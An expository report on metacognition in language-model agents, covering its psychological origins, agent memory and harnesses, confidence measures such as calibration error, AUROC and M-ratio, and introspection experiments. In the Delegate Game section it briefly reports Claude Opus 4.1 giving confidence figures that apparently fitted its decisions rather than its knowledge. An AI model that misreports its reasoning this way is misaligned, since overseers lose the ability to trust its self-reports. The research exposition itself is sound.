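# Metacognition in AI agents: learning from experience, seeking knowledge, and how to test for both

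## What metacognition means for a language-model agent

Metacognition is a system's capacity to monitor and regulate its own cognitive processes. Psychologists developed the concept to describe how people judge what they know and decide what to study next. Since about 2023, researchers have also applied it to large language models (LLMs), the text-producing neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It matters most for agents, which are language models that act in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line, and see the result of each step.

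Suppose somebody asks a retailer's finance agent on Monday for last quarter's refunds in the northern region. The agent has never seen the company's database, which has two tables with plausible names and an amount column that gives no currency. Monitoring would mean judging, for example, that its reading of the amount column is a guess and that its total has perhaps an even chance of being right. Control would mean acting on that judgement, such as by comparing a few rows with a known invoice or asking which table to use. On Tuesday, a similar request comes in for the same database. Learning would mean going straight to the right table because the agent found out on Monday that the other one is an old copy. An agent can monitor and control itself perfectly on Monday but fail to learn, and so repeat all the same checks and wrong attempts on Tuesday.

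### Origins in the study of human memory

The concept of metacognition comes from developmental psychology, where John Flavell gave it an influential formulation in 1979. The standard account of the loop between monitoring and control is Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), which splits thinking into two levels. The object level does the remembering or reasoning, and the meta level keeps a running model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops an action at the object level.

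Control alone returns no information, so a system that only controls acts without knowing the state of what it controls. Nelson and Narens also describe the opposite defect, a "spylike" mechanism that has information about the system but no influence over it. An agent has this defect if it correctly estimates a 50 per cent chance that a total is wrong, then enters it in the quarterly accounts anyway.

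Nelson and Narens use the example of a student preparing for an exam. The student sets a target level of mastery for each item, studies it, and judges how well they have learned it. If the judgement falls short of the target, the student gives the item more time, chooses a known strategy and tries again. The student stops studying the item once the judgement reaches the target. This process works only if the judgement is accurate. Nelson and a colleague told college students to keep studying each item until they were sure of recalling it with 100 per cent accuracy, but the students then recalled only 49 per cent. The natural reading is that the students applied the stopping rule correctly but their monitoring was inaccurate. However, the experiment allowed only one round of study per item, and Nelson and Narens accept that motivation may also have played a part.

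This is also why Nelson and Narens refused to take introspective reports at face value. They treated people's reports about their own minds as data to be explained, much as a specialist in optics studies a telescope to learn what it shows correctly and what it distorts. The same approach suits language models. When a model writes "I am 90 per cent sure", we can't treat that as a measure of its accuracy until we have checked how often it is right when it says so.

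Psychologists further divide metacognition into three components, and *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), applies them to machines. Metacognitive knowledge is what one knows about one's own abilities and strategies, including when to use each strategy. Metacognitive regulation is using that knowledge to plan and evaluate. Metacognitive experience covers the passing states that arise during a task, such as confidence or the feeling of knowing an answer one can't recall. For the agent on Monday, "I tend to misread currency columns" would be knowledge, and the decision to look up an invoice would be regulation. Its low confidence in the total is the closest it comes to metacognitive experience. In humans that term refers to subjective states, but describing an agent as confident doesn't require assuming that it has any.

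### How an agent is built, and why it forgets

An agent may produce an answer in one place and check it in another, whereas a person does both with the same brain. The central part of an agent is the model, whose weights (the billions of numbers adjusted in training) determine how it continues a text. The model can read only its context, which is the text it is given when it produces its next output. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, compare the context to working memory: it starts with the standing instructions, or system prompt, and accumulates the states and actions of the task so far.

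The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools and keeps it running. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines it by four conditions. A harness must have a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation, since without one the system answers once and stops. It must have tools and a way to manage what enters and leaves the context. It must also have at least one control mechanism that works whether or not the model obeys, such as ordinary code that checks whether a repair the model reports has really happened. This last condition complicates the study of metacognition, because such a check is monitoring in the full sense of Nelson and Narens, and its result can send the agent back to work. The agent as a whole therefore monitors, but it does so through code that a programmer wrote, without the model judging anything about itself.

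Developers normally train a model and then freeze it, so its weights on Tuesday are the same as they were on Sunday. Some researchers have tried alternatives, though. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave a model a damaged copy of itself to repair. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, says the hard part is finding which of 27 billion parameters to change. An ordinary agent leaves its weights alone and works in sessions, continuous runs that each end with an empty context. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

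Anything an agent needs to carry over from Monday's session to Tuesday's must therefore be stored outside the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a shift of burden. A bare model has to keep all continuity in a temporary prompt, and memory moves it into a lasting store. The store can be simple. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the model a directory of files that it can create, read, update and delete, and that persist between sessions. The service in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* keeps a full log of events outside the context, but an entry in that log affects the model only once it is fetched back. ChatGPT and Claude now both recall past conversations by returning old text, or a summary of it, to the context, though users may have the impression that the model itself remembers them.

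Agent designs differ in whether the model or the harness decides what to store in memory and when to look it up. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agent memory, implements both basic options. In one, the memory operations are tools, and the model chooses whether to call them and with what content. In the other, the harness fetches related memories before every turn and stores the exchange after it, whatever the model does. A user who sees only that a task went well cannot tell which design the agent used.

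Nelson and Narens observed that people sometimes judge how well they have learned something by consulting what is still in short-term memory. Such judgements predict recall a minute later but can mislead about recall in an exam next week. Preliminary results suggested that a short delay before judging helps. The problem is especially severe for an agent, which loses its context when the session ends. If the whole layout of a database is in its context, the agent can correctly judge "I know this database now", but that judgement becomes false when the session ends unless the agent or its harness has written the layout down.

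### One word, several definitions

The literature on language models does not use the word "metacognition" in one way, and Liu and colleagues say outright that it lacks a clear definition. Many papers mean simple reflection and revision, in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and writes another. In the survey's judgement this often has only a loose connection with the psychological concept. The narrower definitions it collects pull in different directions:

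- Li and colleagues mean a model's ability to evaluate its competence from its internal representations.
- Lu and colleagues speak of "metacognitive confidence", the model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true.
- Fleig-Goldstein's "meta-reflection" is the capacity to keep performance up by changing strategy when the constraints of a task change. It counts only where sticking to the old strategy would have hurt, and where the change leaves observable signs.

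These three definitions differ enough that an agent can meet one and fail another. An agent that feels certain about the wrong table has high metacognitive confidence in Lu's sense but evaluates its competence badly in Li's. If an agent's internal state registers that a query is going wrong but the agent continues anyway, it meets Li's definition but not Fleig-Goldstein's. A crude rule in the harness that switches method after two failed queries might even produce the signs that Fleig-Goldstein's definition requires, without any introspection. A claim that language models have or lack metacognition therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

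Engineers have added working definitions of their own. Valiente and Pilly (2024), in *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, reduce metacognition to two parts: an estimate of the agent's chance of completing the task, and a choice of strategy that makes use of it. One of their two systems does not rest on a language model. It is a simulated robot with a learned model of its surroundings, to which they attached an extra output that predicts whether the robot will succeed and in which fifth of the allotted time. The robot then adjusts its internal state s before acting, by the rule

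s ← s + β ∇ₛ Σᵢ ψᵢ(s),

where ψ₁ to ψ₅ are the five success predictions and β sets the size of the step. In words, it shifts its state in whatever direction raises the predicted chance of success, and acts from there. This is the loop of Nelson and Narens in one line, with the ψ terms doing the monitoring and the update doing the control. In the experiments of Valiente and Pilly, agents with such a loop solved unfamiliar tasks more effectively than a standard reinforcement-learning agent and purely prompt-based language-model agents. But the loop runs because its designers built it in, and it runs the same way every time.

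### Loops that designers run and loops that agents run

Liu and van der Schaar centre their proposal on this last point. They study self-improving agents, so the process the agent supervises is learning itself, whereas most other work looks at how an agent solves a single problem. They call for three components. Metacognitive knowledge is what the agent knows about its own capabilities, the demands of a task and the available ways to learn. Metacognitive planning is deciding what to learn next and how. Metacognitive evaluation is tracking progress and judging whether the chosen way of learning worked well. An agent that concludes "My query failed because I joined the wrong tables" is doing ordinary reflection on a task, whereas one that concludes "Reading the documentation first saved me more time than trial queries did, so I will start there with the next database" is reflecting on how it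 learns.

People or the agent can run each of these components. Liu and van der Schaar call the process extrinsic where human designers have fixed it in advance and intrinsic where the agent runs it. They compare three well-known systems:

| System | What the agent decides | What its designers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STaR, a method for training models to reason | Nothing about its own learning | The order of tasks, the training method and the test of success |
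| Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft | Which skill to attempt next, in view of those it has | The procedure for acquiring a skill |
| Generative Agents, simulated characters in a small town | Daily plans, and conclusions about themselves that shape later plans | The reflection mechanism and its trigger |

They make two arguments against extrinsic loops. First, a procedure that suits one kind of task may fail on another, and then a human has to step in again. STaR, for example, trains the model on reasoning that led to a correct answer, so it needs tasks whose answers are already known. Second, a fixed procedure can become outdated as the agent improves. Anthropic reports an example from its work on agent harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too soon as it neared its context limit, so engineers had the harness reset the context. The resets became "dead weight"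 with Claude Opus 4.5, which no longer had this habit.

The positive half of the argument is weaker. Voyager outperformed versions of itself with externally guided learning, including one that followed a curriculum by experts. This is evidence for letting an agent choose its own tasks, but it comes from a single game. The three systems do such different things that comparing them shows little, and Liu and van der Schaar themselves call for systematic studies before anyone treats the advantage as established. They also favour sharing the work between humans and the agent, for example with humans setting the goals and limits and the agent managing its learning within them, because an agent with full control of its own learning could get stuck repeating unproductive work or drift away from what people want.

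One could object that an agent's reflection isn't "intrinsic" if a person wrote the prompt that tells it to reflect. Liu and van der Schaar reply that humans start every agent off, and that the label should depend on who makes the decisions during learning. This seems a sensible criterion for their purpose, but it means that an agent can count as intrinsically metacognitive even if it would never have reflected without the prompt.

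### Three senses of "genuine"

People who ask whether an agent's metacognition is genuine may be asking any of three questions, which this report labels SOURCE, INITIATIVE and EFFECT.

An agent passes SOURCE if its judgement about itself draws on the model's own state. This is in line with the definition of introspection that Liu and colleagues cite, which is knowledge that originates in internal states and that external observers cannot reach. Suppose that on Monday the agent rates its total as doubtful because nearly everyone makes mistakes with databases that have unlabelled currency columns. The rating may be right, but the agent doesn't pass, because it relied on a general fact that any outsider with the transcript could have used to give the same rating.

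An agent passes the test for INITIATIVE if it checks, asks, searches or takes notes without instructions to do so in its prompt or harness. The boundary is blurred in practice, since a memory tool whose description recommends saving useful findings already partly prompts the agent to take notes.

An agent meets the EFFECT criterion if its metacognition improves its later behaviour, whether on the next query or the next day.

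The finance agent can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. If the harness stores every exchange on Monday and returns the relevant ones on Tuesday, the agent picks the right table at once. Itَ passes EFFECT but fails INITIATIVE, and SOURCE doesn't apply because the model never judged itself. If there is no automatic storage and the model chooses to write a note saying that amounts are in euros when they are in dollars, the agent shows INITIATIVE, but the note makes Tuesday's total worse. Valiente and Pilly's robot arguably meets SOURCE, because its success estimate comes directly from its internal state, and the estimate improves its actions. But it fails INITIATIVE because its designers built in the loop.

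Failing one of these is not always a problem. A finance team that wants correct refund totals needs only EFFECT, and has no reason to care whether the programmer or the model is responsible for getting them right. SOURCE matters when nobody can check an answer and people have only the model's own statement to rely on. INITIATIVE matters in situations that no designer foresaw, because no one has written a prompt for them.

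None of the three requires consciousness. Liu and colleagues cite work in psychology and philosophy which holds that metacognition can operate without the individual being aware of it, and they hold that it can operate functionally in a language model. They also report a more sceptical view, that models which predict text word by word have no real metacognition and only reproduce patterns of human self-assessment from their training data. Researchers can test much of this view without settling whether models have inner experience. If a model only reproduces the way people write about hard questions, it should express doubt on questions people find hard, even when it answers them correctly, and express little doubt on questions people find easy, even when it gets them wrong.

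## How confidence is read out and graded

To test whether a model is less confident when it is wrong, researchers need to score its confidence in each answer and compare those scores with whether the answers were correct. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed that language models can, to a useful degree, tell the questions they answer correctly from those they get wrong. Much of the later work builds on that result.

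Kadavath's team relied heavily on probabilities inside the model. Most people now use the leading models through interfaces that hide those probabilities, so researchers usually ask the model for a percentage instead. Many models also write out long reasoning before they answer, which seems to affect how well they judge their answers. Besides asking whether a model has some sense of its errors, researchers now try to measure how good that sense is, separately from how good the model is at the task.

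### Where the number comes from

The cheapest source is token probabilities. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one, and then picking one. If the finance agent gives "euros" a probability of 0.9, that 0.9 can serve as its confidence in the currency. For an answer of L tokens, Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, averages the logarithms:

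confidence = (1/L) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Dividing by L keeps a long answer from getting a low score merely because it contains more tokens. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so using them requires no extra model computation, but researchers can use them only where the developer reveals them. The probabilities reflect how naturally the text flows as well as how likely it is to be true, so a fluent wrong answer gets a high score, as Cacioli points out. A score can also be too low because a model that strongly favors one currency may split its probability between "euros" and "EUR". To avoid this problem of wording, researchers can show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of the word "True".

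Asking for a percentage works with any chatbot and adds only one line of output, but models tend to reuse a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer knowledge questions, mathematics problems and questions built around common misconceptions, and to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78 and 92 per cent of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68 per cent of the questions, and was right on only 79 per cent of those. Unusual scales made this pattern clearer. When Dai and Wang asked for a number between 3 and 38, more than half of every model's reports were still multiples of five, and about a fifth of Qwen3-30B's reports fell well outside the range.

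Stated confidence can also be incoherent. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this by asking models for their confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Only one option can be right, so the four numbers should add up to 100 per cent. The average totals were roughly 198 to 315 per cent when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and 135 to 243 per cent when they appeared as the user's. Totals were too high with every method of reading confidence, including the probability of "True", so switching to probabilities doesn't fix the problem.

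Another approach is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If the finance agent arrives at the same total in eight runs out of ten, its confidence is 80 per cent. This requires no access to the model's internals, but ten runs take ten times as much computation as one, and an agent that changes records can't safely repeat its work. Someone must also decide which answers count as the same, which is easy for a total but hard for a paragraph. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that the result depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Answers can also agree because they share a mistake, as when the agent reads the outdated copy of the refunds table in all ten runs.

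The last source is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its next token. Running a trained probe takes little compute, but training one requires access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known answers. A probe trained on trivia may not work on database queries. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but does not show that the model uses it.

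### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

A model is well calibrated if its answers at 70 per cent confidence turn out right 70 per cent of the time, and likewise at every other level. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

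calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the number of all answers. Zero is the best possible score.

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over all answers, without bins. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are again better.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high the confidence is overall. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The score is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 when every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

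Suppose two models each get 70 per cent of their answers right. The first assigns 70 per cent confidence to every answer. Its confidence equals its accuracy, so its calibration error is 0, but comparing its confidence in a right answer with its confidence in a wrong one always gives a tie. The second assigns 95 per cent to every right answer and 30 per cent to every wrong one. Its confidence is 5 points too low on seven answers in ten and 30 points too high on the other three, so its calibration error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.125.

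| What the model says | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 95% when right, 30% when wrong | 0.125 | 0.029 | 1 |

Calibration error can rank a less useful model higher. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and always says 70 has no calibration error, but a finance team using it can't tell which three totals in ten need checking. With a model that varies its confidence, the team could accept every total marked 95 and check every total marked 30, even if that model's calibration error is worse. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks these two models correctly, but it also improves when a model simply knows more. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always says 90 scores 0.09, compared with 0.21 for the model that always says 70, though its confidence is no better at showing which answers are wrong.

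Real models can be badly calibrated yet passable at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), people and chatbots guessed what 20 rough sketches showed. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged less than one correct guess out of 20, yet afterwards estimated that it had got about 14 right. Its AUROC for individual guesses was 0.74, not significantly different from people's 0.79, though the 0.74 is a rough estimate because it rests on fewer than 30 correct guesses. Models did poorly in both respects on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that five models had average confidence of 74 to 82 per cent but were right 65 to 69 per cent of the time. Even on their wrong predictions, their confidence averaged 69 to 80 per cent.

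AUROC also allows a fair comparison between ways of reading confidence, as long as the models and questions stay the same. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models two-choice questions that people had answered in an earlier study. The models' stated confidence reached an average AUROC of 0.573, against 0.714 for people, while their token probabilities did about as well as people's confidence. In a separate task, 37 of the 54 models placed the same wager on every answer, so their wagers carried no information about errors. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) likewise describes token probabilities as generally better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. So a model's token probabilities often contain information about its errors that its stated confidence leaves out.

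Training can improve the confidence signal. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained small models so that what they report knowing matches what they can answer. AUROC rose to about 0.75 at every model size they tried; the 3-billion-parameter model started at 0.601.

More capable models don't reliably have a higher AUROC. On 108 two-choice medical questions, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.919 for gpt-5 and 0.644 for the smaller gpt-5-nano, but 0.873 for gpt-4.1-nano, which is older and also very small. A stronger model, gpt-5.5, has no AUROC because it gave no wrong answers to rank below the right ones. It was underconfident on these questions, with an average confidence of only 79 per cent.

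### Separating self-monitoring from skill

AUROC is also flawed because it depends on which questions are in the test. Suppose half of a test asks for the capital of France and half for next week's lottery numbers. Any model that is sure of the capital and unsure of the lottery numbers will score close to 1, even if it has no finer sense of when it is wrong. Psychologists address this problem with signal detection theory, which they developed to measure how well an observer tells two kinds of stimulus apart.

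The theory starts with skill at the task. Suppose the finance agent has to decide, for many columns, whether the amounts are in euros or dollars. Its hit rate is how often it answers "euros" when the amounts are in euros, and its false-alarm rate is how often it answers "euros" when they are in dollars. Its sensitivity is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. With a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent, z is about 1 and −1, so d′ is 2.0. An agent that answers "euros" nine times in ten whatever the column contains has equal rates and a d′ of 0. This is how the measure separates skill from a mere preference for one answer.

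The next step uses the confidence reports. Imagine an ideal observer whose confidence follows exactly the same evidence as its answers, with nothing lost on the way. For any given d′, the theory predicts how often such an observer would be confident when right and how often when wrong. Researchers run this calculation backwards. They take the confidence an agent actually gave on its right and wrong answers, and find the d′ at which an ideal observer would have produced the same pattern. That value is meta-d′, and dividing it by the real d′ gives the M-ratio:

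M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If the agent's d′ is 2.0 and its meta-d′ is 1.4, its M-ratio is 0.7. Such an agent gets about 84 per cent of its answers right, but its confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer who gets about 76 per cent right. An M-ratio of 1 means that the agent's confidence reflects all the information it used to answer. The ratio can exceed 1, for instance if the agent notices something relevant only after answering.

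The M-ratio should let researchers compare a strong model with a weak one, or an easy test with a hard one, though perhaps not perfectly. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) cites recent work disputing that the ratio is wholly independent of task skill and of a general tendency to be confident.

### The M-ratio in practice

Dai and Wang obtained M-ratios from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2 when models stated their confidence on the usual scale of 0 to 100. They then changed only the scale. On a scale of 0 to 20, every model's M-ratio rose, to 0.68 for Qwen3-30B and 0.95 for GPT-5.2. On a scale of 60 to 100, every model's M-ratio fell, to 0.69 for GPT-5.2, because the models clustered their reports near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. An M-ratio computed from stated confidence therefore partly measures how well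 a model handles the scale.

Cacioli used token probabilities instead. Four open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 trivia-style questions at seven temperatures, giving 224,000 answers. In the first version of the paper, Mistral ranked first on AUROC (0.861) and last on M-ratio (0.852), while Gemma 2 ranked last on AUROC (0.752) and joint first on M-ratio (1.048). Cacioli called the rankings fully inverted, although one of the Llama models came third on both. The result seemed to show that choosing the model with the best AUROC could mean choosing the one with the weakest metacognition.

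Cacioli has since withdrawn this finding. An open trivia question offers no choice between two alternatives, so there is no independent d′ to measure. The first version calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from how well token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, which keeps their ratio close to 1 for any model. Cacioli now measures how much knowing a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is correct. This measure ranks the four models in the same order as AUROC. Liu and colleagues' survey still cites the inverted rankings as a reason to prefer models with a high M-ratio.

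The survey also lists M-ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 from stated confidence alongside 0.85 to 1.05 from token probabilities. It credits the higher range to a different team, but the numbers match Cacioli's first version. Token probabilities may well carry more information about whether an answer is correct than stated confidence does. Hou and colleagues' comparison supports this, but these two ranges don't, because they come from different models and different questions, and the flawed calculation would give ratios near 1 for almost any model. Cacioli's objection seems to apply to Dai and Wang as well, since they too calculate d′ from the confidence reports. Their result about the scale is safer, because meta-d′ alone also rose for every model when the scale changed to 0 to 20.

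A more direct test for users is to let a model answer only the questions it is most confident about and see how much its accuracy improves. Cacioli did this with the more confident half of each model's answers. The base version of Llama 3 went from 47.8 to 74.0 per cent correct. Gemma 2 gained less, going from 62.7 to 80.1 per cent. Gemma 2 is still the better choice of the two for a user who wants the most accurate answers, even though its confidence is less informative.

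### Long reasoning and estimates after the fact

*A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* (Sha, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 17 models. Larger models reasoned better but were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and in some model series the smallest did this best. Sha and colleagues attribute this to the long chains of reasoning that large models write, which they say raise accuracy but interfere with self-assessment. When they trained small models on the reasoning of large ones, the small models' self-assessment also got worse, which makes it less likely that size alone is responsible. But according to Liu and colleagues, all the tasks involved manipulating digits, so the effect may not extend to an agent whose reasoning includes looking things up.

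Cash and colleagues tested whether models revise their estimates of their own performance after doing a task. In the sketch game, players first guessed what five practice drawings showed and saw the correct answers. They then predicted their score on the next 20 drawings, guessed those without feedback, and estimated how many they had got right.

| Average out of 20 | Predicted before | Estimated after | Actually right |
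|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.9 |

People's estimates became slightly more accurate, while both chatbots' estimates became less accurate. The models failed to judge from their own attempts how the game had gone, as a person does by remembering that they struggled with half the drawings. This differs from failing to learn from results, because nobody had shown the models their results.

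Cash and colleagues conclude that language models lack the capacity to learn from their own experience. Their other experiments don't fully support a claim this general. In both trivia games it played, Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated its score more accurately afterward than it had predicted it beforehand. In one, it predicted 14.8 correct answers out of 22, got 13.2, and then estimated 13.7. Claude Sonnet improved in one game and got worse in the other, and people did not improve in one of them. The models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

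### Why agent work is harder to grade

A multiple-choice test has a fixed set of options and an answer key. With two options, it also has the hits and false alarms that d′ requires. Open-ended work usually has none of these, and errors in grading the answers can distort the assessment of a model's confidence. Cacioli's original scoring program compared each answer with a list of accepted ones, and it marked down correct answers from the wordiest model. Those errors largely produced another of the paper's earlier findings, that more accurate models had less informative confidence. Even after Cacioli corrected the program, a manual check found that 18.4 per cent of the answers it rejected were right, with a rate more than twice as high for some models as for others.

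These were trivia questions with answers a few words long. The finance agent might deliver a two-page report in which the total is right, the currency is wrong and one of the explanations is half true. A single right-or-wrong grade loses most of this detail. The average token probability of such a report mostly reflects its phrasing, since only a few of its tokens state the total.

Confidence is also harder to grade in agents because they can act on their doubts. Suppose the agent gives its first total a 40 per cent chance of being right, so it looks up an invoice and corrects the mistake. If a researcher pairs the 40 per cent with the final total, the agent looks underconfident, even though its doubt was justified and useful. To grade the doubt fairly, the researcher would have to record and mark the first total as well.

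The simplest workable design is to ask the agent, just before it delivers its result, how likely that result is to be right, and then compute the Brier score and AUROC over many runs. Each run may take hours and need an expert to mark it, so researchers will have far fewer data points than the thousands of answers in a trivia test. The runs must also include enough successes and failures. In the sketch game, Cash and colleagues had to leave 11 of Gemini's 30 rounds out of one analysis because Gemini had guessed nothing correctly in them, while gpt-5.5 got every medical question right, which left no failures to analyze. Researchers therefore need tasks that an agent sometimes fails, and harder ones each time models improve, which makes it difficult to compare scores from one year to the next.

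## Whether self-assessment draws on the model's own internal state

A model can rank its right answers above its wrong ones just by noticing which questions look hard, which an outside observer could also do. Neither AUROC nor the M-ratio can distinguish this from a judgement that draws on the model's own internal state.

Asking the model about itself is no more reliable, since it may only repeat how people write about their own minds. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a range of tests, including a questionnaire on which people rate from 1 to 5 how well statements about their own thinking apply to them. A model can score well on it by answering as a thoughtful person would.

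The SOURCE criterion requires what researchers call privileged access, which is information a system has about itself that an outside observer could not work out from its inputs and outputs. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that privileged access is necessary for introspection in a strong sense, but they also require second-order computation, in which one state inside the model represents another. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal number passes a threshold. The rule would be accurate and would use information outsiders lack, but nothing in it represents the model's state as a state.

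### Letting the subject decline

Psychologists who study animals can't ask them for self-reports, so they give the animal a perception or memory task of varying difficulty and let it decline a trial. An animal that mostly declines the trials it would have failed seems to monitor its own uncertainty. Sceptics replied that simpler explanations also fit, for example that the animal has learned to avoid a certain kind of stimulus. According to Singh and colleagues, the debate advanced only when researchers combined behavioural and neural evidence.

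In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted the animal tests into two games for language models. Both start with a baseline test that records how each model answers 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 questions about obscure facts, in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. The 17 models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

In the Delegate Game, the model first sees 50 questions along with a teammate's results on them. It then gets new questions and either answers each one or hands it to the teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The model isn't asked for a confidence rating, so it gains nothing by sounding humble or sure. If it has a usable sense of what it knows, it should keep the questions it got right at baseline and delegate the others.

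The model could also do this by delegating any question that looks hard. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations to measure how strongly baseline correctness predicts the decision after controlling for surface features. These included the question's topic, length and share of non-alphabetic characters, plus human difficulty ratings for the science questions. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer, and controlled for that estimate too.

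Many models still showed a significant correlation, but it never exceeded 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and few models showed it on all four question sets. Newer models generally did better. Baseline correctness is a crude stand-in for confidence, though, because a model can be sure and wrong. Ackerman's finer measure was the entropy of the model's baseline probabilities over the answer options:

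H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy of a model's probabilities over the options is 0 when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. Its partial correlation with the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. A model's final probabilities come out of its last layer, so it cannot use them while it is choosing a token. Ackerman infers that an earlier internal signal, related to those probabilities, influences the choice.

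Surface features often predicted delegation as well as entropy did, or better, and models misread many of them. For example, several models delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better partner would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual questions. OpenAI's models tended to answer when they should have delegated. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions unprompted, claiming to be correct 22 per cent of the time in one case and 64 per cent in others, apparently to suit the decision.

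Even the correlation with entropy might arise without monitoring. The token for "delegate" competes with the tokens for the answers, so a high probability on one answer could leave little for "delegate". Ackerman tested this with a version in which the model first chooses only whether to answer, and is shown the question again if it chooses to. The correlation shrank, but most of the models retested still showed it, so competition between tokens is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

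### Predicting one's own answer

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it would say. The model sees a question from the baseline test and reads that its earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was. It has to choose a different answer, but the prompt doesn't show the old one. Models change some answers merely because the prompt is different, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version which says that the earlier response "was lost in transmission". The score is

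(change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) / (1 − change rate in the neutral version)

A model that changes 20 per cent of its answers in the neutral version and 60 per cent in the game scores 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5, and most scored far less.

A model could change its answer more often by picking at random, by picking options it considers implausible, or by making its choices noisier. Ackerman checked for each of these on the multiple-choice questions, using the models whose token probabilities were available. Random picking didn't fit the results, because when a model's first answer was wrong, it chose the correct option more often than chance. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both question sets. Even their behaviour was odd, because a model that can't tell what it said before could change its answer 75 per cent of the time by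 picking blindly among the four options, and every model stayed well below that rate.

Success in this game still doesn't require a model to inspect itself, since it can answer the question again and see which answer comes up. The same issue arises in a dispute about self-prediction. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own responses and compared them with other models trained on the same facts about those responses. The models predicted their own responses better than the other models did, which suggests privileged access. Singh and colleagues point out, however, that a model has privileged access without any second-order representation if it computes its response internally and then reads off the property.

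Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that one model may do better than another at the prediction task without introspecting, simply because the two were trained on different data. They therefore compared 21 open models with near-identical ones, and found no sign that a model's reports about language reflected its own knowledge in particular. This is compatible with the result from Binder and colleagues, who had to train their models before a strong effect appeared, whereas Song and colleagues tested whether introspection emerges without such training. Singh and colleagues describe later work in which Song's group set a stricter standard, requiring a model's self-report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

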